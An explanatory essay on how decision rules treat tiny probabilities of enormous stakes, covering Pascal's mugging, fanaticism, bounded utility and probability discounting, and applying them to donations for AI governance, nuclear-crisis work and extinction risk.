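An error that is equally likely to go either way doesn't change the expected value. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2.5%, the average is still 1.5%, and the second programme still comes out ahead. But the people who supply such estimates may be optimistic about their own projects. If they say 1.5% when the true chance averages 0.5%, the certain programme is twice as good. This bias of one percentage point reverses the ranking, and it would be very difficult to detect.

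A one-point error matters much more for some terms in the donor's formula than for others. If the baseline risk is 11% instead of 10%, the gift's value rises by a tenth. But if the campaign is estimated to raise the chance of adoption by 1 percentage point, a one-point error could double the gift's value or reduce it to nothing. In the climate model's pessimistic case, an error of that size could even turn a 0.5-point benefit into a 0.5-point harm.

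A campaign can do harm, for example by provoking organised opposition. Suppose it has a 60% chance of raising a good law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points and a 40% chance of lowering it by 2 points. The average effect is a gain of 0.4 points. If the chance of helping is 50% instead, the average effect is zero, and a gift to the campaign cannot have a positive expected value, however high the stakes. At 45%, the average effect is a loss of 0.2 points, and the expected harm grows with the number of lives at stake.

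## Arguments over whether tiny probabilities should decide

The donor's calculations so far have counted only the 8 billion people alive today. If people who could live in the future count too, the stakes are much higher, and a far smaller chance of preventing a catastrophe can outweigh a certain benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known version of this argument in 2013. As Tarsney (2026) recounts in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. (Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential.)

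The claim comes from a single multiplication. Bostrom supposed that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years. If each of them lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, which is a 1 followed by 16 zeros. One millionth of one percentage point is 1 in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸:

> 10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million

If the donor counts only people alive today, a gift with a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe saves 80 lives in expectation, so the health charity that saves 100 is the better choice. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the same gift is worth a million times as much as one to the charity.

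Bostrom also considered a future in which humanity spreads to other stars and runs minds on computers, with room for the equivalent of 10⁵² lives. Even giving that figure only a 1% chance of being right, he concluded that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives, in a passage that Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) quotes. The numbers in the passage multiply to 10³⁰, ten billion times as many. The error doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument, but that is itself a reason for unease, because with stakes this large, almost no mistake about costs or probabilities would change the conclusion.

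Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad question how large the stakes are. Preventing extinction this century doesn't secure the next billion years if humanity faces a similar danger in every later century. If the risk were 10% per century, humanity would survive an average of only nine centuries after this one. At a billion lives per century, that is 9 billion lives, so Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would be worth 90 lives instead of 100 million.

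Tarsney describes the reply that the danger might be temporary, because better technology, wiser institutions and settlements on other planets could reduce the risk to almost nothing. He thinks it would be overconfident to give this less than a 0.1% chance. Even a 0.1% chance of 10¹⁶ lives would make the tiny reduction worth about 100,000 lives. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario that is probably false, so the reply works only for someone already willing to let small probabilities decide.

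### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Bostrom had himself published a story in 2009 that makes this kind of reasoning look absurd. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying. But if he gives the promise a 1 in a quadrillion chance of being true, the mugger only has to promise more than a quadrillion times the value of the wallet. Anyone who maximises expected value would then have to hand over the wallet. Philosophers now use *Pascal's mugging* for any case in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff seems to oblige someone to make a real sacrifice.

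Pascal could answer that bigger promises are less believable. If the probability he assigns to the mugger keeping the promise falls tenfold whenever the promise grows tenfold, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This works only if the probability falls that fast, which isn't guaranteed. Philosophers usually discuss gambles with known probabilities, to separate the question of how likely a payoff is from the question of how much a tiny chance of it should count.

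*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or on speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly fail, but if it succeeds, vast numbers of blissful lives could exist in the far future. Even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value as long as enough lives are at stake.

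The general principle behind such verdicts is *fanaticism*:

> For any probability *p* above zero and any finite good *v*, there is a finite good *V* so large that a chance *p* of getting *V* is better than getting *v* for certain.

Anyone who maximises expected value has to accept fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. For example, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance beats saving 100 lives for certain once the prize is more than 10¹⁰² lives. But fanaticism is a weaker claim than expected value maximisation, because it requires only that *some* prize be large enough to justify the gamble. A fanatic could turn down the mugger's offer and still think a better one would be worth taking.

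Most people find fanaticism hard to believe. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* gives the common objection that it seems wrong to give up a guaranteed moderate benefit for an action that almost certainly won't work. Wilkinson doubts that our intuitions about this are reliable. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People who treat 1% as zero will object to a 1 in a billion gamble whether or not they have a good reason. Such mistakes are a reason to trust the intuition against fanaticism less, but they aren't evidence that fanaticism is true.

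### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that avoiding fanaticism is harder than it looks. In its example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then keeps offering further exchanges, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

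| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks favorable, but a person who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that they could have stopped when they had a better than 99% chance of ten billion years.

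Every ranking of these tickets has an unattractive feature. A *reckless* ranking puts the last ticket above the first and, more generally, puts a tiny chance of a large enough prize above any sure thing. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a *timid* ranking, one of the trades is not worth making, because at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in the probability of winning it. On a *non-transitive* ranking, every trade is worth making, but the first ticket still ranks above the last.

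The argument doesn't depend on the devil's particular numbers. If a ranking isn't timid, another trade is worth making whichever ticket you hold. Enough of these trades, each lowering the probability slightly, will take it from 100% down to any level above zero. If each ticket is better than the one before and the ranking is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the ranking reckless.

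Few of the philosophers in this debate want to give up transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with their original option and less money. Philosophers who keep transitivity must choose between recklessness and timidity.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity leads to odd choices about modest and unlikely prizes, though it can seem like sensible caution when a prize is already enormous. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of producing the golden ticket, which saves 1,000 lives. A timid person might refuse to lower that chance to 9.9% for any number of lives. Now suppose the golden ticket instead saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This is clearly an improvement, since the ticket will probably save ten times as many people and at worst one fewer.

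Each further round of this change multiplies the large number by ten and subtracts one from the small number. After 1,000 rounds, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person has already refused that gamble, so they must reject at least one round, even though the only downside of each round is a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving one fewer life.

### Why ancient Egypt might matter

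Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face further problems. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a 1 in a million chance of saving any number, however large. If they would also give up saving one life for certain to take a 1 in a million chance of saving some larger number, *N*, their ranking depends on scale. Multiplying the lives at stake in both options by 1,000 reverses their preference, because they would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a 1 in a million chance of saving 1,000 × *N*. Yet the probabilities and the ratio of lives saved are the same in both choices.

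If they instead prefer even the smallest sure benefit to the gamble, their preferences must change abruptly somewhere between 1 in a million and certainty. At that point, no prize at one probability, however large, is better than a trivial prize at a slightly higher probability. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. Many opponents of fanaticism would accept that scale matters, because they think people should be more cautious when more is at stake.

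His next argument adapts an old objection from population ethics, which studies how to compare worlds with different people in them. Nobody can change how well the ancient Egyptians lived, so their lives shouldn't affect what it is best to do now. But under some ways of avoiding fanaticism, they do. Suppose someone gives a world with *n* million good lives a score of *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), so that the score approaches 1 but never reaches it. They can add 1 million good lives for certain or take a 10% chance of adding 100 million. They choose the option with the higher expected score:

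| Good lives already lived | Add 1 million for certain | 10% chance of adding 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.099 |
| 100 million in ancient Egypt | 0.9902 | 0.9906 |

The sure thing is better if nobody has lived a good life before, but the gamble is better if 100 million ancient Egyptians did, so this person would have to consult an Egyptologist before choosing.

Wilkinson argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces some version of this problem or a related one, which he names after Indology, the study of India. In the related problem, someone knows they would rank two options the same way whatever they learned about the past, but refuses to rank them that way before learning it.

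Beckstead and Thomas use distant galaxies to make a similar argument. A 1% chance of creating a million good lives is clearly better than a 0.01% chance of creating 1,000. Suppose that a galaxy nobody can affect will contain 1,000 good lives in exactly the cases where the first gamble would succeed. If we count the lives in both places, the choice is between a 1% chance of 1,001,000 lives and a 1.01% chance of 1,000. If the distant galaxy makes no difference to which option is better, the first option must still be better, because it offers far more lives at a slightly lower probability. The same reasoning works with other numbers, so it rules out timidity, and anyone who keeps transitivity must then accept fanaticism.

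### Gambles that are better than all their prizes

The case against fanaticism begins with the *St Petersburg gamble*. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The gamble saves 2 lives if that happens on the first flip, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each extra flip is half as likely but saves twice as many lives, so every possible number of flips adds one life to the expected value:

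> ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The gamble's expected number of lives saved is infinite, so anyone who maximises expected value should prefer it to saving any finite number of lives for certain. Yet the gamble always saves a finite number, and half the time it saves two.

Tarsney shows that the problem extends beyond expected value. Fanaticism implies that for any sure thing, there is a prize so large that a small chance of it is better. By choosing each prize this way, someone can build a coin-flipping gamble that a fanatic prefers to any of its prizes.

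That preference can lead a fanatic to choose badly. Suppose three tickets each save a number of lives that depends on when a coin first lands tails. The two blue tickets use the same coin, and the green ticket uses a different one.

| First tails on | Chance | Large blue ticket | Small blue ticket | Green ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 1/2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Flip 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Flip 3 | 1/8 | 32 | 16 | 8 |

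A fanatic must choose one of the blue tickets. The large one always saves twice as many lives as the small one. But anyone who takes the large ticket will see how the blue coin lands and then be offered the chance to swap the result for the green ticket, whose coin is still unflipped. The fanatic prefers an unflipped gamble of this kind to any definite number of lives, so they will swap however the blue coin lands.

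If they think ahead, they will realise that choosing the large blue ticket means ending up with the green one. The small blue ticket is better than the green one, so they choose the small blue ticket. They are certain to save half as many lives as they would have by keeping the large blue one. Tarsney considers this a strong argument against fanaticism, though he allows that fanatics might reply that infinite gambles cause problems for everyone. Nobody can offer a gamble with unlimited prizes, so the argument is a test of whether fanatical preferences are coherent, not a warning about a situation donors will face.

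The same kind of gamble is also a problem for the argument from distant galaxies. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) calls the general principle behind that argument separability. It says that if one option is better than another, it is still better after the same distant events are added to both. He then compares three gambles. W is the St Petersburg gamble, which saves 2, 4, 8 and so on lives. X and Y have the same odds but always save one life fewer (1, 3, 7 and so on). For any number of lives, W is at least as likely as X or Y to save at least that many, and for some numbers it is more likely. Philosophers call this *stochastic dominance*, and almost all of them accept that it makes W better.

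Separability implies that W here and another W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there. Russell links the gambles with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X saves one life and Y saves one fewer than twice what W saves. If it lands tails, X and Y change places. Each gamble keeps its original odds; X, for example, still has a 1/2 chance of saving one life and a 1/4 chance of saving three. Yet X and Y together always save exactly twice as many lives as W, so separability would make two copies of W better than a pair of gambles that always saves just as many lives.

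Separability can't be true in general if stochastic dominance is. A fanatic could keep a version that applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is all the galaxy argument needs. But the reason for believing separability was that distant events seem irrelevant, and that reason applies however many outcomes a gamble has. Russell finds a similar conflict in the principle behind Wilkinson's Indology argument. He concludes that these arguments for fanaticism are unpersuasive and that every consistent view is very strange, but not that fanaticism is false.

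### Limiting how much outcomes can count

One way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how much any outcome can count in a decision. In expected *utility* theory, people multiply probabilities by utilities, which don't have to rise in proportion to the number of lives. A utility with an upper limit is called *bounded*. The score in the Egypt example was bounded, since no world could score more than 1. On that scale, a 1 in a quadrillion chance can add at most a quadrillionth of a point, so the mugger can't get the wallet just by promising more. The St Petersburg gamble also has a finite expected utility if utility is bounded.

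The ceiling has other problems besides the dependence on ancient Egypt. Near the top of the scale, people must be extremely cautious, because even a vast improvement adds almost no value. Some philosophers accept a ceiling on the value of a single person's extra years but find it harder to believe that the millionth person saved matters less than the first.

A ceiling also doesn't stop small probabilities from deciding many realistic cases. Tarsney points out that people rarely choose between a sure thing and a slim hope of avoiding certain disaster. A voter's preferred candidate already has some chance of winning, and one vote changes that chance slightly. Similarly, humanity will probably survive or die out whatever one donor does.

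Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in a million, and 10 billion good lives will follow if humanity survives. Extinction scores 0 on the earlier scale and survival scores 0.9999. Someone can either save 1,000 lives for certain or reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. The reduction is worth only 100 expected lives, so saving the 1,000 has the higher expected value. But the reduction raises the expected score about ten times as much, because another 1,000 lives barely affect a score already close to its limit. In this case, a person with bounded utility gives *more* weight to a tiny change in probability than someone who maximises expected value.

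### Ignoring small probabilities

Another solution, *small-probability discounting*, is to treat very unlikely outcomes as if they couldn't happen. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton defended versions of it in 2014 and 2019. A threshold of 1 in a million lets Pascal keep his wallet. It also reduces the value of the St Petersburg gamble to 19 lives, because the chance that the first tails comes on any particular flip from the 20th onward is below the threshold.

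Smith argues that people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule for them must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so with a margin of error they may also ignore outcomes with a probability just above zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need its own margin of error. If people may ignore chances below 1 in a million, they may also ignore chances below 2 in a million, then 3 in a million, and eventually chances of any size.

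Smith's preferred version is also of limited use against fanaticism. When a gamble has finitely many outcomes, he would set the threshold below the probability of the least likely one, so no outcome would be ignored. His version handles the St Petersburg gamble, which has infinitely many outcomes, but not the mugger's offer, which has only two.

Monton objects to a common defence of expected value, that people who maximise it will do well in the long run. People live only once, he argues, so someone who keeps taking 1 in a billion gambles will almost certainly die before any of them succeeds. Wilkinson thinks this objection has some force for choices about a person's own life but less for moral choices, because many people make those and some of their gambles will succeed.

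This reply is weaker for extinction than for most other causes. If 100,000 donors each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of curing a different disease, they will cure one on average. Donors all trying to prevent the same catastrophe can't rely on their results averaging out in this way, because that one catastrophe will either happen or not.

A fixed threshold also makes decisions depend on how people group outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas consider a 50% chance of ten years of happy life. As a single outcome, this is far above any reasonable threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways. If someone lists 10 million of these ways as separate, equally likely outcomes, each has a 1 in 20 million chance. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the person would ignore them all and treat the offer as worthless.

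Splitting up outcomes in the same way can also hide a deadly risk. Suppose a poison will certainly kill someone within a year but is equally likely to do so at any second. A year has more than 31 million seconds, so the chance of dying in any particular one is below the threshold. Someone who treated each second as a separate outcome would ignore the risk entirely. Ignoring only outcomes that are much less likely than the most likely one avoids discarding every outcome, but the result still depends on how someone divides them.

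How choices are grouped creates a similar problem. Suppose that not wearing a seatbelt adds a 1 in 10 million chance of death to each car journey. Someone with a threshold of 1 in a million would ignore that risk on every journey. But over 50,000 journeys, the added risk is about 0.5%, which they wouldn't ignore if they decided once, for life, whether to wear a seatbelt. Likewise, a campaign's chance of success could be above the threshold while each donor's share of it is below.

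Yoaav Isaacs, in a 2016 reply to Smith, and Petra Kosonen, in a 2022 Oxford dissertation, raised a related objection. Discounting can conflict with dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some cases. Suppose two vaccines are identical except that one also has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving an extra 1,000 lives. That vaccine is plainly better, but someone who ignores the extra chance will be indifferent between the two. They could use ignored outcomes to break ties, but if the better vaccine costs one cent more, there is no tie to break, and they will choose the worse one even if the extra chance is of saving a billion lives.

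Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version called *tail discounting*. A person sets aside the very best and very worst results of each option, up to a fixed total probability, and uses them only to break ties. Because the rule doesn't ignore outcomes one by one, the answer doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides them. But Kosonen has shown that people who follow such a rule can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than they needed to be.

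Tail discounting also gives full weight to many small changes in probability. Suppose someone ignores the worst 0.01% of outcomes and the risk of extinction is 10%. Most of that risk lies outside the ignored part, so lowering it from 10% to 9.999% counts in full. If the risk were only 0.005%, they would ignore it completely. This distinction is strange for anyone who objects to tiny reductions in extinction risk outweighing guaranteed benefits.

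A rule could instead ignore small *changes* in probability, but Tarsney shows that such a rule leads in a circle. Suppose someone would always rather save one extra life for certain than affect the outcome in a 1 in 1,000 case, however many lives depend on it. They start with a raffle of 1,000 equally likely tickets, each of which saves 1,000 lives. The first change adds one life to every ticket and takes 1,000 lives off ticket 1. The second adds one life to every ticket and takes 1,000 off ticket 2, and so on. They prefer each change to leaving the raffle as it was, but after 1,000 changes every ticket saves 1,000 lives again.

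This person approves of every change. After 1,000 changes, each ticket has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,000, so the raffle is the same as at the start. With a threshold of 1 in a trillion, returning to the start would take a trillion changes, and nobody would ever get that far. Tarsney accepts that this makes the problem less serious in practice, but he still considers it a serious drawback.

### Permitting a range of attitudes

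In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney defends *constrained permissivism*, concluding that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. People may use a utility function with any upper bound, as long as better outcomes always get higher scores. They may also leave some choices between safe bets and long shots unranked. Tarsney rejects full fanaticism because of the problem with the coloured tickets, and the circular raffle leads him to reject ignoring every small change in probability.

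Leaving options unranked can seem risky. Suppose someone has no preference between saving 100 lives for certain and a 1 in a billion chance of a vast future. They might give up saving the 100 lives for the gamble, then give up the gamble to save 99, which is a worse result than if they had made neither trade. Tarsney answers that a rational person who turns down the 100 lives must plan not to settle for 99 later, so their past choices fill in some of the gaps in their preferences.

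To hold this view, Tarsney has to reject what he considers the most compelling argument for fanaticism. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger and each holds one raffle ticket. Under one plan, the person whose ticket comes up is saved. Under another, everyone is saved if ticket 1 comes up, and otherwise nobody is. Each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance under either plan. If only individuals' chances matter, the plans are equally good, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 1,000 people is as good as saving one for certain. With a quadrillion people, the same reasoning applies to a 1 in a quadrillion chance. (Tarsney's formal argument is about people who might come into existence.)

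He responds with a story in which a black hole is about to destroy the Earth, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two escape ships. Each ship depends on a different theory of physics being true, and the two theories are equally likely. Under the first theory, the universe contains millions of other civilisations, while under the second it almost certainly contains none. Each person's chance of survival is the same with either ship.

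Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to build the ship that works in the empty universe, because a civilisation will then probably survive somewhere whichever theory is true. If he is right, something matters besides each individual's chances. Someone who thinks morality is only about what happens to individuals may disagree.

### How background uncertainty narrows the disagreement

A view that permits so many attitudes may still give the donor guidance. Tarsney argues that in practice most reasonable rules agree with expected value much more often than their definitions suggest. The reason is *background uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about parts of the world that a choice doesn't affect. For example, nobody knows how many people and animals have lived, or how good their lives were. When this uncertainty is large enough, the option with the higher expected value can stochastically dominate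 a safer one.

Suppose one option saves a life for certain and another has a 1% chance of saving 200. The long shot has twice the expected value but doesn't dominate, because it has only a 1% chance of saving at least one life. Now suppose that the value of everything else in the world is also uncertain, with a 50% chance of being within about 700 lives' worth of the best guess. The table shows the chance that the world's total value reaches each level:

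| Total value, compared with the best guess | Do nothing | Save one life | 1% chance of saving 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 1,000 lives below | 81.606% | 81.624% | 81.639% |
| At least equal | 50.000% | 50.050% | 50.091% |
| At least 1,000 lives above | 18.394% | 18.412% | 18.435% |

The long shot has the best chance of reaching each of these levels and every other level. A cautious person who wants the world to be at least "good enough" should therefore choose it, wherever they set that standard, and so should someone with bounded utility.

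The result depends on the distribution used to represent the uncertainty. The table uses a Laplace distribution, which makes extreme values more common than a bell curve does. With a bell curve, the safe option would keep a slight advantage in the very worst cases, so neither option would dominate.

The agreement also ends when the probability is small enough. For a long shot with an enormous prize, Tarsney gives an approximate threshold:

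> **smallest probability that dominates** ≈ lives saved by the safe option ÷ spread of the background uncertainty

The spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the table's example it is about 1,400 lives, so a long shot with a large enough prize dominates saving one life only if its probability is above roughly 1 in 1,400. Tarsney argues that in the real world, uncertainty about past humans and animals alone makes the spread at least billions of lives. If the spread is 1 billion lives and the safe option saves 100, the threshold is 1 in 10 million, far below the donor's invented figure of 1 in 100,000.

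Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500, roughly the cost of saving a life through public health. A cautious estimate, based on spending $250 billion to reduce the risk from biotechnology, is that $3,500 would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 7 trillion. A more optimistic estimate is about 1 in 3 billion. He then divides both by 100, because humanity might survive and still never achieve most of what it could. His threshold for this case, which also takes animals into account, lies between the two results. He thinks a careful analysis would probably favour reducing the risk, but on the cautious estimate a person could reasonably choose to save the life.

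The argument assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally and adds up, and that donors care about how good the world is as a whole. Some donors care instead about the difference they personally make. The welfare of past animals is irrelevant to that difference, and these donors still face a 99% chance of achieving nothing.

Even for people who accept these assumptions, stochastic dominance doesn't justify every sacrifice. At any moment, a person has a minute chance of unknowingly carrying a new disease that could wipe out humanity. With Bostrom's larger numbers, someone maximizing expected value might have to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work for the rest of their life. Tarsney thinks the reduction in risk is probably too small, relative to the sacrifice, for stochastic dominance to require this, so it can be rational to go out to dinner.

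## Applying the decision rules to AI governance

The decision rules disagree most when the chance of making a difference is tiny. For a donor who could save 100 lives instead, Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty no longer supports the long shot once its chance falls below roughly 1 in 10 million. A rule that ignores small probabilities might set its cutoff at 1 in a million. Whether AI policy funders need to settle these disputes depends on their own chances of making a difference.

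### Which chance matters

Thornley disagrees both with people who dismiss work on AI risk as a Pascal's mugging and with those who reply that it can't be one because the chance of catastrophe is high. To show what is wrong with the reply, he imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley promises to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

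Thornley responds to the mugging objection by arguing that one person's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe isn't that small. He argues that the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. His essay claims only that the chance is far higher than "1 in a bajillion", and commenters asked him for an actual figure. One also asked how high the chance would have to be to justify a career, rather than an easy precaution like wearing a seatbelt.

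The chance that an argument reaches the president through four introductions depends heavily on how likely each person is to persuade the next. If each has a 10% chance, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000, and if each has a 1% chance, it is 1 in 100 million. Neither figure includes the chance that the president then does something that prevents a catastrophe.

Another commenter defended the reply that Thornley criticises, saying that people usually make it when discussing what governments should do. Thornley accepted that if the risk is high, a government probably has a good chance of reducing it, but he thought the same assumption was much too doubtful for an individual. The donor makes an individual's choice, even though the money is meant to change what a government does.

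### Estimates for real efforts

A few people have published the kind of figure the commenters wanted. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), Eric Neyman estimated the effect of donating to Bores's campaign for Congress. He put the chance that Bores would lose his primary by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, and the cost of winning one more vote at $300. On those figures, $300,000 would raise his chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, which is about $190,000 per point.

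Neyman thought that money given on the campaign's first day would be 2.5 times as effective as money given in 2026, because a strong start attracts endorsements. He also subtracted 10% in case opponents spent more in response. The result was about $85,000 a point.

He then estimated how much a victory would reduce existential risk. He thought that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for about 10% of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later hold a more powerful office:

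> 5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

One donor could legally give at most $7,000. Giving that much on launch day would have raised Bores's chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points and lowered existential risk by about 1 in 6 million.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives estimates for a whole career instead of a donation. A "microdoom" is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. In a model where each extra worker adds less than the one before, one more career prevents 49 microdooms. In a simpler model, raising the number of workers from 350 to 10,000 removes 10 percentage points of risk, so each additional person prevents about 10 microdooms. The post calls these models extremely naive, and they assume that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

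| Effort | Source of the inputs | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million for the nuclear crisis network | Experts' medians | 1 in 800 |
| The same | Superforecasters' medians | 1 in 8,300 |
| One career in AI safety | *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | 1 in 20,000 |
| $500,000 for the federal AI law campaign | Invented | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 million for the crisis network | Experts' medians | 1 in 400,000 |
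| The same | Superforecasters' medians | 1 in 4.2 million |
| $7,000 for Bores on launch day | Neyman | 1 in 6 million |

These chances are small, but far larger than the 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ in Wilkinson's example. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in a million would ignore only the last two rows, and someone with a threshold of 1 in a billion would ignore none. The rules therefore give different answers for some real efforts, mostly when one person's contribution is small.

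The figures may be too high, since Neyman was asking readers to donate and the career models start from a high estimate of the risk. Bores lost the June 2026 primary by 39% to 35%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). That result can't settle whether Neyman was right, because he had given Bores only a 20% chance of winning, and by his figures a $7,000 gift would leave the result unchanged more than 99.9% of the time.

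### Everyday one-in-a-million risks

Gregory Lewis, who works on reducing existential risk, argues against calling a 1-in-a-million chance a Pascal's mugging, because people sensibly act on such chances all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a crash on fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still train for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Each pre-take-off briefing prevents only a tiny fraction of a crash on average, yet most people would think badly of a pilot who skipped it.

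Lewis's other examples include voting and asteroids. In an election with *N* voters, one vote has a chance between 1/*N* and 10/*N* of deciding the result, so with more than 10 million voters the chance is below 1 in a million. The chance that an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth is about 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers look for one. Lewis allows that different reasoning may be needed for far smaller probabilities, such as 1 in 10⁶⁰.

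These examples make it hard to defend a rule that ignores every chance below 1 in a million. But they don't show that the donor should trust a figure of 1 in 100,000, because airlines have counted how often engines fail and the donor has no comparable record. If airlines make 30 million flights a year and a precaution prevents a crash on 1 flight in a million, dropping it would cause about 30 extra crashes a year, which people would notice. The donor's figure could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone noticing.

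A commenter on Lewis's essay suggested drawing the line by the quality of the evidence, so that even a chance of 1 in a trillion deserves full weight if it comes from good astronomical records, but a number that someone more or less made up does not. Lewis agreed that weak evidence matters but preferred to account for it by lowering the estimate. He argued that once a sceptical donor has cut an AI figure by several orders of magnitude, they should treat the result like any other probability.

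Lewis's approach seems better, because one part of an estimated chance can be well supported while another is guesswork. Neyman used election results and a statistical model to estimate how often primaries are close, but he had no such support for his estimate that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. The donor can discount the second estimate heavily while still using the first.

The examples also take less time than AI work. A pre-flight briefing takes minutes and voting takes perhaps an hour. One critic who accepted odds of about 50 in a million for an AI safety career thought they justified a minor commitment but not a working life. Others replied that people fight in wars and campaign for unlikely laws at similar odds. The critic was not persuaded, because soldiers and campaigners may be acting out of duty or loyalty without having considered the odds.

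### What a million dollars buys

For the nuclear crisis network, the donor can compare lives saved directly. On the median answers in the survey by Williams and colleagues, each $1 million lowers the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2.5 in a million (experts) or 0.24 in a million (superforecasters). If the war kills just enough people to count as a catastrophe, 10 million, then:

> **experts:** 10 million × 2.5/1,000,000 = 25 lives
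>
> **superforecasters:** 10 million × 0.24/1,000,000 = 2.4 lives

That is $40,000 per life on the experts' figures and about $420,000 on the superforecasters'. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that its recommended programmes have saved a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (mosquito nets). At those prices, $1 million saves about 180 to 290 lives, at least seven times as many as the crisis network would save on the experts' figures.

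But 10 million deaths is the minimum, and a larger war would change the comparison:

| Deaths in the war | Lives per $1 million, experts | Lives per $1 million, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 25 | 2.4 |
| 100 million | 250 | 24 |
| 1 billion | 2,500 | 240 |

With the experts' figures, the network matches the health charities if the average catastrophe kills between 70 and 115 million people, but with the superforecasters' figures it would have to kill between 760 million and 1.2 billion. Two people who agree about decision theory could therefore disagree about where to give because one expects a regional war and the other a global one.

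Counting future generations can also reverse the result. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of these wars would lead to human extinction, and that a trillion people would otherwise live in the future. Each war then prevents a billion future lives on average, even if it kills only 10 million people directly. Work to prevent such a war would save about 2,500 lives per $1 million in expectation using the experts' figures, and 240 using the superforecasters'. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives instead of a trillion, the result from the experts' figures rises to 25 million.

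Fanaticism matters only at this last stage. The $1 million has a 1 in 400,000 chance of preventing a war but only a 1 in 400 million chance of preventing extinction, and nearly all of the 25 million lives depend on the smaller chance. A donor who counts only the 10 million deaths in a war will choose the health charity whether or not they accept fanaticism.

Preventing near-term extinction may not make a vast future much more likely. Some critics argue that it mostly leads to futures that are only slightly better, such as one where humanity dies out a little later. A commenter illustrated the more usual view with a healthy 22-year-old stranded on an island, whose only way home is a dangerous week on a raft. If they survived that week, they would probably live for decades more. The commenter agreed, though, that the analogy can make the value of preventing extinction look more obvious than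 it is. It holds only if today's dangers are unusual, which is the uncertain assumption that Bostrom's critics attack.

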